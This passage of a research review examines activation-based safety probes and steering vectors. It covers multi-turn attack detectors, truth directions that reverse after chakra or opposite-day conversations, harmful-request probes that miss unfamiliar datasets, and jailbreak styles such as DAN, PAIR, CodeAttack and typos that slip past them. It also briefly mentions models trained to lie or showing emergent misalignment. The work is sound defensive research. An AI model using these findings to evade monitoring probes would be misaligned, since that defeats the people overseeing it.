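They leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so their tests don't show whether a curved boundary holds up better as a conversation goes on. Domain adaptation theory doesn't settle the question either. Allowing more kinds of boundary can lower the joint error, because one of the new boundaries may work in both settings, but it can also raise the discrepancy, because there are more pairs of boundaries that might disagree.

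### Detecting attacks from the path of activations

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) uses the conversation's history more directly, by measuring how far the model's activations move from turn to turn. Kulkarni reasons that a multi-turn attacker has to build trust, change direction and then escalate, and that each phase moves the activations somewhere new. An attack should therefore trace a longer path through activation space than an ordinary conversation, whatever the path's direction.

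Let vₜ be the activation at the end of the user's t-th message, taken from one of the middle layers. Kulkarni computes five numbers at each turn. To illustrate them, suppose the activations have only two coordinates and the first three are (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 10). At the third turn the numbers are:

- the length of the latest step, ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖, which is 6
- the cosine similarity between vₜ and vₜ₋₁, about 0.92
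- the total length of the path so far, 5 + 6 = 11
- the change in step length, 6 − 5 = 1
- the average step length, 11/2 = 5.5

A set of decision trees scores each turn using these five numbers and the activation, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. On 797 conversations written by a language model, the trees detected 76.2% of attacks when given only Gemma 3 27B's activations and 89.6% when given only the five numbers. Given both, they detected 93.8% and falsely flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations.

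Part of that gain may come from the length of the conversation. Kulkarni dropped the turn number from the inputs because it let the detector rely on length, and detection improved slightly. But the total path length divided by the average step length is the number of steps (11/5.5 = 2 in the example), so the trees can still roughly approximate the conversation's length. The total also can't fall from one turn to the next, so a long, friendly chat may eventually cover as much distance as a short attack.

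Detectors trained only on the synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless real conversations that Kulkarni selected from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all of which had at least seven user messages. One high-scoring turn is enough to flag a conversation, so false alarms become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

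Training on three sources (the synthetic conversations, the real chats and a benchmark called SafeDialBench) gave much better results. The best detector, on Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. But its test conversations came from the same three sources. When Kulkarni removed SafeDialBench from the training data, detection on SafeDialBench fell to 0%. Removing the harmless real chats from the training data raised the false alarm rate on real chats to 100%. Even when trained on all three sources, the detectors caught only 47% to 71% of attacks in the real chats.

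The sources also define attacks differently. In the synthetic data, each turn has a label for its place in a planned escalation, and the first openly harmful turn comes on average 81% of the way through. In the real chats, a turn counts as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged that one message, and the first such turn comes about a quarter of the way through. A detector that had learned to associate attacks with late turns would be wrong about many of these chats, even if it measured the path well. Some of the failure to transfer may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations.

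The path measures did not carry over well between models either. Separate detectors for four models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, each detected 89% to 96% of synthetic attacks. But when Kulkarni trained on the five numbers from one model and tested on another, the average F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms) was 50.4%, compared with 62.7% to 73.1% when training and testing used the same model. Anyone who switches to a new model would have to collect its activations on labelled conversations and train the detector again.

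## Factuality and ethics directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues fitted directions that separated true answers from false ones in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They found that a conversation could reverse the ranking, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The reversal mainly affected questions about the conversation's own subject. After a chat in which chakras were taken seriously (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions), false answers about chakras scored as factual, while true answers to general knowledge questions still scored higher than false ones.

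### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions, balancing the correct answers between yes and no so that a direction that only detected the word "yes" would do no better than chance. They put each question to the model as a user's message, filled in each answer in turn as the model's reply, and recorded the activation after the answer. Each question gave one factual case and one non-factual case, and logistic regression found the w and b that best separated the two kinds. They also fitted an ethics direction using questions about right and wrong.

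To follow a question through a conversation, they compared the scores of its two possible answers:

margin = s(factual answer) − s(non-factual answer), where s = w·x + b

The margin is positive when the direction ranks the two answers correctly and negative when it ranks them backwards. Suppose the question is whether chakras show up on an X-ray, and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

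| Context | Score of "no" (factual) | Score of "yes" (non-factual) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| A conversation lowers both scores by 4 | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| A conversation reverses the order | −3 | −1 | −2 |

In the second row, a threshold at 0 would label both answers non-factual, but the margin has not changed, because b and any shift common to both answers cancel out. A negative margin therefore means that the direction ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The average margin over many questions can be negative even when the direction ranks most pairs correctly. For example, if nine questions have a margin of 1 and the tenth has a margin of −20, the average is −1.1.

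### Opposite day

The simplest test was a short, hand-written game in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted replies, the assistant follows this rule by saying that it is not opposite day. It then answers two practice questions, claiming that every Fortune 500 company is in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

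After a few turns, the factuality and ethics directions had both reversed. The model's accuracy on general factual questions also dropped, from 99.0% with no earlier conversation to 11.8%.

A fairly benign explanation for this reversal is that the direction tracks the answer the model is expected to give, rather than the true answer. The two are the same when no game is in progress, so a direction fitted then could track either. They differ during opposite day, so a direction that tracked the expected answer would reverse, as this one did.

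### A direction refitted with opposite-day examples

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, labelling every answer by whether it was true. A direction that merely followed the expected answer would now be wrong about much of its own training data. (A direction that works in both settings exists only if the joint error is low.)

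They then tested the refitted direction in two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras. The margin stayed positive on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The original direction, fitted without opposite-day examples, gave similar results, so adding those examples did little to prevent the reversals.

The consciousness conversation also caused a problem for a fixed threshold, because scores for all answers moved towards the non-factual side. The factual and non-factual answers also reversed order relative to each other.

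The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern. The figures below are the percentages of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | |
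| Chakras | 77.8 | | | 0 |

The effect extended beyond the topic of the conversation, as talking about chakras also lowered the model's accuracy on questions about itself by more than a quarter. The percentages for the two topics are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness and 9 on chakras, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 77.8% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. A bigger limitation, which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, is that each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they could test only a few conversations. The labels are also less certain for consciousness than for general facts such as the size of the sun, because whether a language model is conscious is disputed.

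### Scripts, arguments and stories

In most of these tests, the researchers measured Gemma's activations as it processed a script it had not written, sometimes one from a different model. When Gemma wrote its own replies instead, the margins on the conversation's topic reversed in much the same way. A developer can therefore look for such reversals by replaying old transcripts, without recreating the conversation with the current model.

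A direction can also reverse quickly and repeatedly. In another script, two copies of a language model take opposite sides in a debate about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was arguing.

One extra exchange partly undid the damage from the chakra conversation. The user told the model that it was being evaluated and asked it to report anything wrong with its earlier replies, and the scripted response criticised those replies. The margin on chakra questions rose substantially but did not become positive. The margin on general questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A late correction is therefore an unreliable way to restore a probe.

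Stories moved the scores much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores hardly moved. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, gaining consciousness moved them somewhat more. Two stories are too few to tell how much of the weaker effect comes from the fictional label and how much from the content. They do show that false statements in the text aren't enough on their own to reverse a direction.

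### Other models, layers and methods

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker versions of the same reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This suggests that a test on a small model could miss the problem. It is not clear evidence that the problem grows with size, because the smallest model may have been worse at using the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day reversals of factuality and ethics on Qwen3 14B, though with more noise. They could not run the longer tests because the model initially got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, and a direction can't meaningfully reverse on questions the model answers at random.

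In Gemma 3 27B, factuality became reliably readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the results were fairly consistent from there on, so choosing another layer would not have avoided the problem.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that classifies a question's yes and no answers consistently. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After a conversation, these directions' accuracy on questions about its topic was often at or below chance. This result doesn't depend on averaging margins, so a few extreme questions can't explain it. The directions often fell below chance on general questions too, which makes them less stable than the ones fitted with labels.

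### Steering at different points in a conversation

To steer the model, a direction has to act before the answer appears, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer. It predicted whether the correct answer was yes or no. Adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes when there was no earlier conversation, as intended, but more likely to say *no* to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation.

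But after the consciousness conversation, the vector still pushed answers towards yes. A developer who had checked the method only in that conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long contexts.

Steering can also go backwards for other reasons. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies vectors in three models, including Gemma 3 12B, that detect a concept correctly but push the model away from it when added. A vector that steers the wrong way may therefore still detect its concept correctly. In the chakra case, though, the same vector had worked normally in an empty context, which suggests that the conversation caused the reversal.

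*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more specific mechanism, in which directions thought to represent correctness instead track the probability the model assigns to each answer. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

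This resembles the chakra result but doesn't quite explain it. After the chakra conversation, the model got every question wrong. The correct answers were evenly split between yes and no, so the model must have said yes to about half the questions and no to the rest. Strengthening its preference on each question would have left the overall balance roughly unchanged, but the steering moved it towards no.

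### Whether the model's assessment changed

The reversed margins might mean that Gemma came to treat the false claims as true for the rest of the conversation, which would fit the fall in accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model was representing the role it had been given, as when its scores reversed with each change of speaker in the argument. They also note that the replayed scripts had similar effects even though Gemma had not made the claims itself.

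The oscillation rules out a slow, lasting accumulation of false conclusions. The model's assessment could still be changing, since a listener persuaded by each speech in turn would also swing back and forth. Evidence about what happens inside the model before it answers is more helpful for telling whether its assessment changes.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed up the study by tracking factuality from layer to layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed one factuality direction from prompts that told the model to be honest and another from prompts that told it to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, began to diverge around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in later layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the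 instruction.

The same pattern appeared when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when the model played a salesperson with an incentive to overstate a product's quality. It also appeared in a task unrelated to honesty, about left and right as seen by another person. No such clean rotation appeared when the model answered wrongly because it didn't know the fact. This supports the idea that a direction can reverse even when the model has represented the fact correctly earlier in the computation.

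It is less clear whether this explains the chakra conversation. Yang and colleagues used short prompts and kept only the trials in which the model followed instructions. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal at nearly every layer where they could detect factuality. If Gemma did retrieve the correct answer first, it did so in layers where their factuality direction couldn't detect it.

### Whether the model is representing a role

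*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple role explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and applied a truth probe to false statements that the character would have believed. System prompts and example exchanges changed the model's answers but barely moved its truth representation.

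Even fine-tuning the model to play the characters raised these statements' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. A model with emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples) scored 0.28 higher on false statements about historical atrocities. When challenged about a false claim, the fine-tuned characters stood by it 14% of the time, while the misaligned model did so 56% of the time.

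Playing a role therefore doesn't always reverse a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues read activations from statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues used the model's reply. This probably doesn't explain the different results, since placing the statements in the model's reply made no significant difference. A more likely reason is that a system prompt makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, whereas the chakra conversation never announced one. Opposite day doesn't fit this explanation well, because the pretence was explicit there and the original direction still reversed.

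Anthropic found a direction in three models that indicates how closely the current character resembles the standard assistant, with consultants and analysts at the assistant end and ghosts and hermits at the other. This direction allows a more direct test of whether a change of role causes the reversals. If it does, the factuality margin should fall as a conversation moves the activations away from the assistant end and recover when they return.

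### Whether the direction ever encoded factuality

A direction can also reverse because it was tracking something else all along. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations can't distinguish them. If the probe has learned the required answer, its predictions of the true value will be reversed in conversations with rivals, where the two are always opposite.

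Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The near-zero score therefore does not show that the model had lost or hidden the true value, which could still be read from the activations. However, the game is an easy case because the prompt contains the secret value, and the probe may only be reading a retained copy.

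Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples served the same purpose as the rival conversations. They also count against at least the simplest form of Yu and colleagues' account. On opposite day the model usually preferred the false answer, so a direction that followed its preferences would have fitted those examples badly.

But fitting a direction with one kind of counterexample removes only one kind of confusion. When Jayabahu took a direction fitted to both allies and rivals and applied it to a version of the game where the model had to work out the secret value, the AUC fell as low as 0.282. A probe refitted on the new version reached 1.000. The refitted direction in Gemma may have failed on chakras for the same reason, because it had been fitted to handle an announced game, which is very different from a conversation that treats a false premise as ordinary fact.

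Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how easily a truth probe can pick up the wrong property. In one test, the instruction was to put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, so the probes were apparently detecting compliance with the instruction.

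They then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. To test it, they gave models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and used the same persona prompt before both the true answer and the persona's false one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.328 for a probe based on asking the model whether it had lied. The new probe's AUC stayed at or above 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues had found the reversals.

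A fixed direction can therefore separate truth from falsehood in Gemma 3 27B even when the model is playing someone who denies the facts. This makes it more likely that the chakra reversal reflects a poorly chosen direction, and less likely that the model had lost track of the truth. The evidence isn't decisive, because von Klinski and colleagues studied only single-turn conversations and facts that the models reliably knew. Applying their probe to the chakra and consciousness scripts would test the two explanations. If the probe's margins stayed positive, the main problem would be how Lampinen and colleagues fitted their direction. If the margins reversed, a long conversation would have an effect that a persona prompt does not.

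### Applying the result to harmful requests

Lampinen and colleagues' experiments concern the truth of answers and, on opposite day, ethics. They did not test a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so it is an inference that a safety direction would also reverse in a long conversation. The worry is reasonable because the directions come from the same kind of linear fit to short examples, and the ethics direction is fairly closely related to a harmfulness direction. If a steering defence reversed as the yes/no vector did, it would push the model towards the harmful reply it was meant to prevent.

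There is also reason to expect harmfulness to behave differently. A conversation about chakras gives the model consistent false answers to continue, while a gradual attack usually includes no statements about whether its requests are harmful. Husieva and Alvarez's finding that separability rose during attacks also suggests this difference. The Bullwinkel study doesn't settle the question because it lacked late harmless responses for comparison.

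Researchers could settle whether the direction reverses by applying the margin score to pairs of replies. They would take one harmful and one harmless reply to the same message, insert each at successive points in a conversation, and subtract the harmless reply's harmfulness score from the harmful one's. A negative difference would mean the direction had reversed.

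## Harmful-request probes on unfamiliar datasets and attack styles

A probe for harmful requests can fail even outside a conversation, when a prompt comes from an unfamiliar dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but caught as few as 0% of the harmful requests in a dataset they had not seen. They concluded that such probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That seems right for the probes they trained, but probes trained on other data have recognised almost all of the same unseen requests. New attack styles are a harder test, and results there also depend on whether a boundary tracks harmfulness or refusal.

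### Probes trained on one pair of datasets

Wang and colleagues used seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on a harmless dataset, Alpaca, and a harmful one, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe's input was the last layer's activation at the last token. They then applied the probes to three new datasets, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench).

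The table gives results for four of the models as percentages. A good probe would flag few Dolly prompts and nearly all prompts in the other two sets.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
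| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probes did worse than guessing, flagging a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones.

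Sentence form may explain this. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". HarmBench and AdvBench requests are also mostly commands, and Dolly contains many questions. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from commands would score almost perfectly in training and then fail in this way. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they ran several controls to see what their probes had learned.

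### Word counts, rewrites and paraphrases

The simplest control was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words and short phrases without using the language model. On familiar data its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so separating these datasets doesn't require the model's activations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports a similar problem with tests for hostile instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads. A classifier that used only text lengths and position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

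The comparison doesn't show that the probes relied on words, though, because a probe that detected harm would also score near 100% on familiar data. Testing the probes and the word-count classifier on new data can distinguish these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues ran the classifier only on familiar data. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran probes and a word-count classifier on prompts from an outside source. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, and the classifier had an AUC of 0.607.

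Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful, so they had learned features that remain when the harmful content is removed.

These figures may overstate the reliance on sentence form. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one of the examples changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some rewrites may therefore look like misspelled harmful requests, and the model's activations may partly reflect the word the misspelling suggests.

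GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing as well. Across three models and two datasets, the share that the probes correctly labelled harmless rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes depended on the phrasing of instructions. But a probe that labels nearly everything unfamiliar as harmless would also do well here, and the results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that many of these probes did so. It would have been useful to paraphrase the original harmful requests too, because if the probes had still flagged them, phrasing could not have been the only cue.

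The last control used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The questions came from XSTest, the over-refusal test mentioned earlier, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful.

Changing the type of probe or the layer it was trained on made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on AdvBench. The first-layer probes were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. At the first layer, the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning, so this accuracy is some of the best evidence that surface cues were enough to separate the training sets.

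### How much the training data explains

When a probe is trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, every difference between them predicts the label, including topic, punctuation and length. As in the earlier example of harmful wording and harmful purpose, the training data gives no reason to prefer the right boundary. If the probe then fails on new data, we learn what it picked up from those two datasets, but much less about what the activations contain.

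In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the training data of SafeSwitch, an earlier system that monitors prompts in the same way. On three models, these probes flagged 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench and 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench, while the best probes in the Wang study flagged 30.5% and 43.4%. Like the Wang study's probes, Doda's read the last token and used a fixed threshold, so neither choice can explain the Wang result by itself. The training data is the most likely cause, although the two studies also used different kinds of classifier.

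Doda's probes still flagged 23% to 36% of harmless XSTest prompts. Training on many more datasets doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained on 29 datasets and had an AUC of 0.998 on familiar data, but 0.81 to 0.92 on datasets held out of training one at a time.

Training on XSTest makes it harder for a probe to rely on alarming words, because the dataset's safe and harmful prompts both contain them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models this way and tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. The probes' AUCs were 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text, so the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

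That advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark with a different style, where the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They were therefore partly detecting the appearance of harm, and "superficial patterns" fairly describes some, but not all, of what they learned.

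### The fixed threshold and the last token

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be low either because a probe ranks prompts poorly or because the threshold does not suit the new dataset. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, even though the probes ranked the OR-Bench prompts better than chance. Some of the probes with low accuracy in the Wang study may also rank prompts well enough to be useful.

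The Dolly results suggest that a new threshold would not completely fix the worst cases. With Llama-3.1-70B and ForbiddenQuestions, 5.4% of harmless Dolly prompts scored above the threshold, compared with only 0.5% of HarmBench requests. The ranking was therefore wrong at least at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues did not report the AUC, which would show whether the ranking was also wrong at lower scores.

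Typos can weaken a probe that reads only a single token. David and colleagues found that an ordinary typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. The rotation shrinks to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens, so a last-token probe is most sensitive to changes near the end of a message. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the last activation by 26.4°, compared with 34.6° between two different prompts. About three typing errors per message reduced the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%.

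The representation at a prompt's last token may also lack information that the model could give if asked. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones in each dataset. The models can therefore recognise harm when asked, but they may not do so by the last token of a prompt that doesn't ask about safety.

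David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to classify the message and probed the activation after that instruction. This raised the probes' average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They do not claim that the resulting probe measures true harmfulness.

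### Harmful requests inside jailbreak wording

Changing the dataset changes both the requests and their style. Doda isolated style by testing the same harmful requests in plain form and inside standard jailbreak templates. The figures are the percentages of prompts that the last-token probe flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
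| Same requests in jailbreak wording | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the jailbreaks, but it would also flag more of the XSTest prompts, and the probes already flagged a quarter to a third of those.

Each probe first compresses the activation's 4,096 numbers into 64 combinations, so it can't detect a change that leaves all 64 the same. Increasing the number of combinations to 1,024 improved results only a little on Llama (78.0%) and Mistral (87.6%), and made them worse on OLMo3 (55.7%). More capacity doesn't help much if the training data contains no jailbreaks to learn from.

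Doda also found that the original probes could detect 9% to 13% of the squared length of the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction would give about 1.6% (64/4,096), so the probes could detect very little of what distinguished the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Much of that difference may be the jailbreak wording, however, so the measurement doesn't show that the probes failed to detect a signal of harm.

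### Scores at earlier tokens

The harmful request usually sits in the middle of a jailbreak prompt, so the signal might be present there and fade by the end. To check, Doda applied the same probes to every token. Doda could match the original request to text inside the prompt for only 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In every matched case, the probe's score rose above the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

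Harmless prompts behave in much the same way, so this is not strong evidence that the harm was visible earlier. On Llama, the highest score anywhere in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, and flagging every prompt with a high-scoring token would have flagged all the harmless ones. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean very little.

The sequence of activations was more informative than its peak. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moves between a few unseen states that each produce typical activations. One model learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score for a new prompt with T tokens is

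s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

where each z is a token's activation reduced to 64 numbers. With a threshold chosen only on plain prompts, this method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks, including about nine in ten of those that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts, so the gain did not come from flagging more of everything.

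It is less certain that the method detected the harmful request. Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the method may have reacted to the templates instead. Prompt length could also have raised the scores. Although the score is an average per token, longer XSTest prompts tended to get higher scores, and jailbreak templates make prompts much longer. Putting harmless requests into the templates would test both explanations.

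### Transfer between attack families

A probe trained on known jailbreaks may learn to recognize only those. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. Because every request was harmful, the probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed.

When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two others. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the type of probe. On Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, it was between 74% and 79%. More flexible probes didn't solve the problem, since linear probes and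 two kinds of neural network all averaged between 57% and 61% across the five models.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt, but they acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

Accuracy is hard to interpret here because some attacks succeed much more often than others. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time. If the test data kept that proportion, as the sample sizes suggest, always predicting that the attack would fail would have been at least 86% accurate on every attack. The probes averaged 55% to 64%. They may have learned how often attacks succeeded in the balanced training data, in which case poorly set thresholds would again explain part of their low accuracy.

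Models trained on the same data can also differ in which attacks succeed against them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 150 small models, some of which differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A probe that predicts which attacks succeed on one model would therefore probably need new training data for the next, even if the developer changed only the seed.

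None of this shows that a boundary between harmful and harmless requests fails across attack families. An attack's success depends on whether the model refuses, and a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

### Boundaries fitted to refusal and to harmfulness

Safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a boundary fitted to such examples can separate the two kinds of request equally well by tracking either harmfulness or refusal. Which one it tracks matters only when harmfulness and refusal don't match, as when a successful jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request.

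Li and colleagues give an example with two probes on the same Llama model, one trained to detect harmful requests and the other to predict unsafe replies. For a violent request that the model refused, the first probe gave a score of 0.998 and the second 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful and the reply was safe, but the second probe would have missed this request if it had been used to detect harmful ones.

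Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Suppose both directions have length 1 and a jailbreak moves an activation 10 units against the refusal direction. The refusal score falls by 10, but the harmfulness score falls by only 1. A boundary fitted to refusal could then put the request on the safe side while one fitted to harmfulness still flagged it. (This is a simplification, because Zhao and colleagues read the two directions at different tokens.)

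Latent Guard is a detector that uses the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also changed the signal little. A boundary based on refusal would probably fail after such training, which removes the refusals.

The choice of token may help explain Doda's results. The probes read the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses rather than by whether the prompt is harmful. Doda labelled the training prompts by harm, but the probes may have learned to detect refusal anyway. If so, the jailbreaks the probes missed should mostly be ones the model answered, which would be easy to check.

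A boundary fitted to harmfulness doesn't always hold either. *HARC* measured both signals in successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, just before the model began its reply, and found a different pattern for each of three attacks.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona framing) | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewording) | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack (code obfuscation) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

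A harmfulness boundary would detect DAN but tend to miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Both signals returned strongly during the replies to DAN and PAIR, and more weakly during the replies to CodeAttack, so a probe applied to the reply as well as the prompt could detect some attacks that a prompt probe misses. This may not work in long conversations, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the activations of harmful replies moved towards the harmless side as conversations went on.

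The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate also has a weak point. In the earlier test, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and the models still answered "No" when steered along the refusal direction. In an online discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The refusal direction also makes "No" more likely, and with harmful requests, adding it changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The unchanged answer for harmless requests therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgement stayed the same. The two directions still had opposite effects on the answer, which is good evidence that they are distinct.

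Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. A boundary fitted to harmfulness might therefore generalize better to new attack wording but worse to kinds of harm missing from its training data.

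## Why methods for learning invariant features fail

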